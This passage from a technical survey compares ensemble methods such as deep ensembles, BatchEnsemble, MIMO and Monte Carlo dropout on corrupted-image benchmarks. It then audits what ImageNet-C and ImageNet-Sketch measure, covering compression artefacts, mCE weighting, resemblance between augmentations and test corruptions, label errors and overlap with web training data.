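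Ensemble members can be made to differ in ways that have fewer drawbacks. Yeo and colleagues' cross-domain ensemble, whose members see differently filtered images, improved robustness without penalising agreement.

Disagreement also eventually falls as networks get larger, even without any attempt to control it. When Abe and colleagues built ensembles from increasingly wide ResNets, disagreement first rose with width and then fell. The ensembles kept improving, first because their members differed more and later because each member was better. If this holds for transformers, averaging will contribute less as the networks grow, but the ensemble will still get more accurate.

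### BatchEnsemble

The most common objection to deep ensembles is their cost, and BatchEnsemble is one of the best-known attempts to reduce it. Its members share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its weights are

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In practice, the member multiplies the layer's inputs by $s_i$, applies the shared matrix and multiplies the results by $r_i$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate networks need four million. Four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

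The saving limits how much the members can differ. Each member can scale a layer's inputs and outputs up or down, but it cannot learn a new pattern of connections between them. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026) reports that BatchEnsemble members trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, even on shifted images, while the members of a deep ensemble did disagree.

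The same paper tests four systems, all using ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and reports averages over five random seeds. These results are indirect evidence about ImageNet-C.

| System | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8 | 2.545 | 0.323 | |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
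| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.088 |

(The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the members' predicted probabilities differ.)

The deep ensemble raised accuracy by 1.7 points and cut ECE by more than a third. BatchEnsemble scored close to the single network on every measure, and its members disagreed with each other less than a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's members did.

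BatchEnsemble may do better in larger networks. The original BatchEnsemble experiments used wider and deeper networks and trained them for much longer. On clean CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble scores 2.0 points above a single WideResNet but 11.7 points below a single ResNet-50 in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the network and the training.

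*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* found that BatchEnsemble improved accuracy on ImageNet-C but not NLL or ECE, and it proposes a remedy. Each member learns a range of plausible values for its pair of vectors instead of one fixed pair, and the system averages predictions over samples from those ranges. This version beat both BatchEnsemble and the single network on accuracy, NLL and calibration, on clean images and on ImageNet-C. With ten components, it adds 0.4% to the parameters of a ResNet-50, whereas a deep ensemble of ten adds 900%.

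### MIMO and Monte Carlo dropout

MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", gets several predictions from a single pass through one network. The network takes $M$ images at once and has $M$ outputs. During training the images are different, and each output learns to classify its own image and ignore the others, since they don't help. At test time the network receives $M$ copies of the same image and averages the $M$ predictions.

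Havasi and colleagues checked whether separate subnetworks form inside the network. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs. The subnetworks' predictions also differed about as much as those of separately trained networks. When the researchers gave a network one input and several outputs, its predictions were nearly identical. Adding the extra inputs and outputs increased the WideResNet's parameters by 0.03% and its computation by 0.01%.

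The subnetworks share the network's capacity, however, so each one gets weaker as their number grows. This is a problem on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 has little capacity to spare. Havasi and colleagues used two subnetworks there and sometimes gave both the same image during training, so that the subnetworks could share some features. They report that MIMO improved accuracy, NLL and calibration over earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions.

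Packed Ensembles, which divides a network's channels among its members, has the same limitation. On clean CIFAR-100 photographs, its accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell from 81.2% with four members to 74.9% with 16. The accuracy of σN-Ens, whose members share features, rose from 80.8% to 81.6%.

Monte Carlo dropout, the dropout method from the 2019 comparison, runs the network many times, switches off random units on each pass, and averages the results. It needs no change to the architecture if the network was already trained with dropout. Each pass acts as a different ensemble member, but all members share the same trained weights, so the method adds no parameters. The computation needed for each prediction grows with the number of passes.

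In the CIFAR-10-C test, Monte Carlo dropout matched the deep ensemble's accuracy within the margin of error, but its NLL and ECE were worse. It still beat the single network on both. On ImageNet-C, however, Ovadia and colleagues found that dropout improved calibration but not NLL.

### Gains by architecture

The table lists gains over a single network of the same kind or, for mixed pairs, over the better member. For ViT-B/16, the gain in accuracy is an average over the five severities, and the reduction in ECE is for severity 5. The reductions for ResNet-50 are differences between medians over all corrupted test sets. Measurements may exist even where a cell is empty.

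| Architecture and ensemble | Test set | Members | Gain in accuracy (points) | Reduction in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deep ensemble | ImageNet-C | 8 | 4.6 (converted from mCE) | |
| ResNet-50, deep ensemble | ImageNet-C | 10 | | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, Monte Carlo dropout | ImageNet-C | 128 passes | | 5.9 |
| ResNet-50, BatchEnsemble | ImageNet-C | 4 | Positive | None |
| ViT-B/16, deep ensemble | ImageNet-C | 4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
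| ViT-B/16, σN-Ens | ImageNet-C | 4 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| ViT-B/16, LoRA-Ensemble | ImageNet-C | 4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, clean | 2 | 2.4 | |
| ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 2 | | |
| CLIP, zero-shot with fine-tuned | ImageNet-Sketch | 2 | 3.8 | |
| ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, deep ensemble | ImageNet-Sketch | | | |
| ViT-B/16, deep ensemble | CIFAR-100-C (indirect) | 4 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
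| WideResNet, deep ensemble | CIFAR-100-C (indirect) | 4 | | |
| ResNet-18, deep ensemble | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 (indirect) | | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| ResNet-18, Monte Carlo dropout | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 (indirect) | | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-18, BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 (indirect) | | −1.1 | 1.5 |

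## Audits of the benchmarks: what the two test sets measure

ImageNet-C contains photographs corrupted by a program, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings collected with a search engine. Both methods introduced flaws that affect what a score means. These flaws have little effect on a comparison between a deep ensemble and one of its members, because both have the same training and classify the same images. They matter more when one side of the comparison has trained on data that resembles the test images, which is common among mixed ensembles and web-trained models. How far a gain on either set would carry over to real fog, real blur or other kinds of drawing is also uncertain.

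### Simulated damage, saved as JPEG

A program generates each corruption in ImageNet-C. It makes fog, for example, by adding a random cloud pattern from the diamond-square algorithm. ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so the program cannot obscure distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does. It also applies only one type of corruption at a time, whereas a photograph taken from a moving car at night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once.

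Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a corruption from the set $C$, and $x$ is a photograph whose correct class is $y$. ImageNet-C gives all 15 types and all five severities equal weight, so its average estimates this quantity only for a camera whose photographs are affected by pixelation as often as by fog, and by severe damage as often as by mild damage. Someone who knows a camera's conditions can choose other weights if researchers publish the error for each type and severity.

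The corrupted images are stored as JPEGs, so compression damages them further, and those with JPEG artefacts are compressed twice. Taori and colleagues tested both stored and freshly computed versions because earlier work had found that compression could confound the results. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, computed the corruptions in memory and warn that this can change scores, especially for fine-grained corruptions. Their plain ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1%, about three points below the 61% implied by the 2019 figures. Different training settings may explain the whole gap, but the gap is about as large as the gain from a small ensemble, so it is risky to compare an ensemble from one paper with a single network from another.

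### What mCE and average accuracy hide

The choice of AlexNet as the reference network for mCE determines how much each corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any network could have served. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of the images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with changed brightness, so one point of brightness error changes mCE 1.6 times as much as one point of impulse-noise error. If a new network has 6 points less error than an old one on brightness, 8 points more on impulse noise, and the same error on the other corruptions, its average error is 0.13 points higher but its mCE is 0.13 points lower.

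The two scores can also rank corruptions differently. ResNet-50's highest corruption error is 89%, on glass blur, but it misclassifies more images with impulse noise (about 77%) than with glass blur (about 74%). Elastic distortion has the second-highest corruption error, at 85%, although ResNet-50 misclassifies only about 55% of those images, one of its five lowest error rates. The mean corruption error of 76.7% does not show these differences.

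An average over 1,000 classes can hide a class that the network never recognises. An ensemble may gain four points overall and still do worse than a single network on a class that most of its members get wrong. Accuracy for a single class is also hard to measure precisely, because each class has only 50 validation photographs and ImageNet-C reuses the same 50 in all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity.

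Accuracy and mCE do not depend on confidence, and a model with a low ECE can still make many confident mistakes. Suppose 2% of an ensemble's predictions have a confidence of 95% but are right only 45% of the time. They would add just one point to its ECE, but over the 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C they would include about 41,000 errors. Accuracy among high-confidence predictions, which Ovadia and colleagues reported for one corruption, would reveal such errors. A full comparison would also list the worst corruption type and the worst classes.

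### Training images that resemble the corruptions

The rules of ImageNet-C exclude the 15 test corruptions from training, but an augmentation used in training can still resemble one of them. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something close to motion blur. Mintun and colleagues found that networks trained with such geometric augmentations classified small motion-blurred images much better, while colour augmentations did not help.

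To measure the resemblance, they passed images through a trained network and recorded how a transformation changed the features in its last hidden layer. For a transformation $t$, this is

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

where $\hat f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations:

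$$d=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert$$

The formula takes the minimum because a few training images similar to a corruption can be enough to keep the error on it low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. Networks therefore generally made fewer errors on a corruption when the training augmentations were closer to it, though brightness was an exception.

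If resemblance explains part of the progress on ImageNet-C, that part should disappear on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new types and kept the ten that were least like the originals. They chose severities that gave a plain ResNet-50 about the same average error as before. The result is ImageNet-C-bar, on which they tested several augmentation methods:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Gain (points) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain (points) |
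|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 17.1 | 48.3 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost almost all of its advantage. DeepAugment combined with AugMix kept a little over half of its gain, so some of its robustness is general.

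Five networks that do not depend mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new set, so it is not simply harder. A small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%, for example, while the error of a network trained on Instagram photographs rose from 38.1% to 39.2%. But the results depend on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be level with ordinary training.

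Mintun and colleagues recommend setting aside some dissimilar corruptions for a final test. The four extra types that come with ImageNet-C are unsuitable because they resemble the main 15.

### Do gains on ImageNet-C carry over to real photographs?

Taori and colleagues found little transfer. Among models with special robustness training or extra training data, they compared robustness to simulated corruptions with effective robustness on unmodified images:

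| Unmodified test images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.52 |

They concluded that averaging over many simulated corruptions does not predict robustness on natural images, although individual corruptions might. Brightness and Gaussian blur were more predictive than most. But training on those two did not produce substantial effective robustness, so the correlation may not be causal.

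Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion, that simulated and real blur gave similar results. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, by searching for each class name together with "blurry". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. The comparison covers larger models, self-attention, varied augmentation and pretraining. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave the lowest error on the real blurry images.

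The same combination also helped on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions. It reduced a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the network's error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was almost unchanged (7.9% before and 8.0% after). Taori and colleagues accept this result and calculate its effective robustness as 11.2 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues found natural shifts on which augmentation helped little. When they trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error rate roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used.

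The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as transfer, not about the data. Taori and colleagues subtract the improvement that clean accuracy predicts, whereas the blur comparison counts any reduction in error. A larger model can therefore pass the blur comparison just by being more accurate on all photographs. The test images also differ. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so a weak correlation there does not show that simulated fog is a poor substitute for real fog. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness transfers when the simulated and real images look alike. This might explain the higher correlations on video frames, which often have blur or compression artefacts. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YTBB frames by 6.3 points.

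The evidence for simulated blur is encouraging but limited. With 1,000 photographs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points. Blur accounts for only four of the 15 corruption types, and the comparison did not include ensembles.

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, and its average accuracy on seven other shifted test sets rose by 5.9 points. Overlap between the training and test images probably inflated this gain. ImageNet-C and two of the seven test sets, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, are all altered versions of ImageNet validation photographs, so the network had already seen many of the same pictures with their correct labels.

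### Errors and ambiguities in ImageNet-Sketch

The researchers collected ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images in English, so it probably under-represents drawings that people rarely label in English.

Some errors survived the researchers' manual check. When Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R, they reused line drawings from an earlier collection, almost certainly ImageNet-Sketch. They left out mirrored duplicates, black images and the "pirate ship" class, whose images were wrong. One bad class in 1,000 has a negligible effect on average accuracy, but it would distort any search for the worst class. Because of this reuse, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not fully independent tests, so similar results on both are weaker evidence than two separate confirmations.

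Other labels may be correct but impossible to infer from the drawing. Hendrycks and colleagues limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes partly because people would struggle to tell a rendition of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes, including some defined by colour, such as "red wine". A black-and-white drawing of a glass of red wine doesn't show that the wine is red, so "goblet" would be a reasonable answer.

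Sketches also lack both colour and texture, so it is unclear which loss caused a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues partly separated the two effects by testing a ResNet-50 on altered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was about 92% on the original images, 87.7% on greyscale images and 62.8% on images with inverted colours. Two filters that changed the texture reduced accuracy to 43.0% and 62.4%. On these small images, removing colour reduced accuracy much less than inverting it or altering texture. ImageNet-Sketch cannot show whether the same holds for sketches, or whether an ensemble mainly compensates for missing colour or for missing texture.

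Because ImageNet-Sketch has no graded severity, researchers also cannot tell whether an ensemble's gain grows or shrinks as drawings become more abstract. Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly address this by splitting the sketches into those that look like photographs and those that don't. Ranking the sketches by how many people recognise them would be better, because the ranking would not depend on which network a researcher uses to sort the images.

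### Web-scale training data

Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ImageNet's annotators were asked for photographs and told to exclude paintings and drawings. A network trained on images from the web, however, has probably seen many sketches. It may also have seen some of the test images, since ImageNet-Sketch came from the web too.

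*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about corruptions. LAION is a family of huge image collections from the web, used to train open versions of CLIP. The researchers searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They also used a standard measure of the distance between datasets' image features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own test set, LAION-C.

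LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web:

- a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours
- shifted strips with altered colour channels
- bent vertical line segments
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers that cover parts of the object
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

LAION-C has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "chair", with each distortion applied at five intensities. Li and colleagues compared 58 models on LAION-C and on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was high and varied little between the stronger models, but it varied widely on LAION-C.

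Strong distortions may make a test set harder by destroying the information that identifies the object, rather than by making the images less familiar. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the six distortions. Its average accuracy over them rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contained enough information to identify the object.

They also tested 19 people in a total of 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. Web-trained models also do well on distortions they have probably never seen, so familiarity with the test corruptions cannot fully explain their robustness.

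Li and colleagues cite two studies by Mayilvahanan and others, from 2023 and 2024, as evidence that test sets with changes of style overlap with LAION-400M. To measure how much a model's score depends on this overlap, researchers have to remove the similar images from the training data and retrain the model.

### Recent scores of single networks

The table lists accuracies for one architecture, ViT-B/16, trained in different ways. Hwang and colleagues measured the first five versions, all of which were also trained on standard ImageNet. The last row, from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, gives CLIP's accuracy without fine-tuning.

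| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with AugReg | 79.2 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 81.8 | 35.8 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | 84.5 | 43.2 | 66.5 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 85.3 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 85.5 | 55.4 | 63.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.7 | 46.1 | 25.5 |

The zero-shot score on ImageNet-C is probably for severity 5 only, as is usual in research on test-time adaptation, so it is not comparable with the other five. At that severity, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in the July 2026 comparison of implicit ensembles scored 39.9%, compared with an average of 59.5% over all severities. All these figures are for a relatively small, older architecture, and the largest models of 2026 may do considerably better.

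Different training works best for sketches and for corruptions. The LAION-2B version is 12 points better on sketches than the ImageNet-21k version with AugReg, but 3.5 points worse on ImageNet-C. Hwang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet-21k version's advantage on ImageNet-C to AugReg, a standard set of augmentations that includes changes in brightness and contrast, two of the test corruptions. Methods that adjust CLIP during testing can also help on one test set and hurt on the other. BATCLIP raised the zero-shot model's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 30.9% but lowered it on sketches from 46.1% to 44.3%.

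Li and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as saturated, but their comparison uses 16 broad classes. With all 1,000 classes, the networks in the table still misclassify at least a third of the corrupted images. An ensemble could therefore still improve a lot on a ViT-B/16 in the full test, even if the corruptions are now familiar to that network.

### Which comparisons of ensembles still hold

When a deep ensemble and a single network have the same architecture, training images and augmentation, neither gains an advantage from having seen similar corruptions or drawings in training. Both are also tested on the same compressed files and scored against the same mistaken labels. The gains of 4.6 points for eight ResNet-50 networks and 2.3 to 4.0 points for four transformers are therefore sound measurements for these test images, but the gain in real fog would have to be measured separately.

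Mistaken labels make an ensemble's gain look slightly smaller. Suppose a single network misclassifies 50% of the correctly labelled sketches and an ensemble 46%, so that averaging removes 8% of the errors. If 5% of all the labels are wrong and both systems fail on those images, the measured errors are 52.5% and 48.7%. The measured gain is then 3.8 percentage points instead of 4, and the measured share of errors removed is about 7% instead of 8%.

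Duplicates mainly make the measured accuracy less precise. Even if every sketch appeared twice, the standard error of an accuracy near 26% would rise only from about 0.19 to 0.27 percentage points.

The audits cast more doubt on the advantage of Yeo and colleagues' cross-domain ensemble over an ordinary deep ensemble. One member of the cross-domain ensemble was trained on blurred copies of ImageNet, and four of the test corruptions are types of blur. Mintun and colleagues' findings suggest that this similarity between training and test images could by itself produce part of the advantage. Testing both ensembles on ImageNet-C-bar would help show how much of the advantage extends to other corruptions.

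The same caution applies to comparisons between ensembling and augmentation. On ImageNet-C, DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced a ResNet-50's error by 17.1 points, almost four times the gain from an ensemble of eight. On dissimilar corruptions, they reduced it by 9.4 points, still about twice the ensemble's gain on ImageNet-C. Deep ensembles add no training augmentation that could resemble the test corruptions, so their gain may shrink less on new corruptions, though this is only a prediction.

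Training data is the main difficulty in evaluating mixed ensembles that include a web-trained member. If the web-trained member is the better one, the fairest comparison is between it and the ensemble, because both benefit from the same web training. Kumar and colleagues' pair of CLIP models scores 52.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 points above its better member. The single network pretrained on LAION-2B scores 55.4%, so changing the training data can matter more on sketches than averaging two models.
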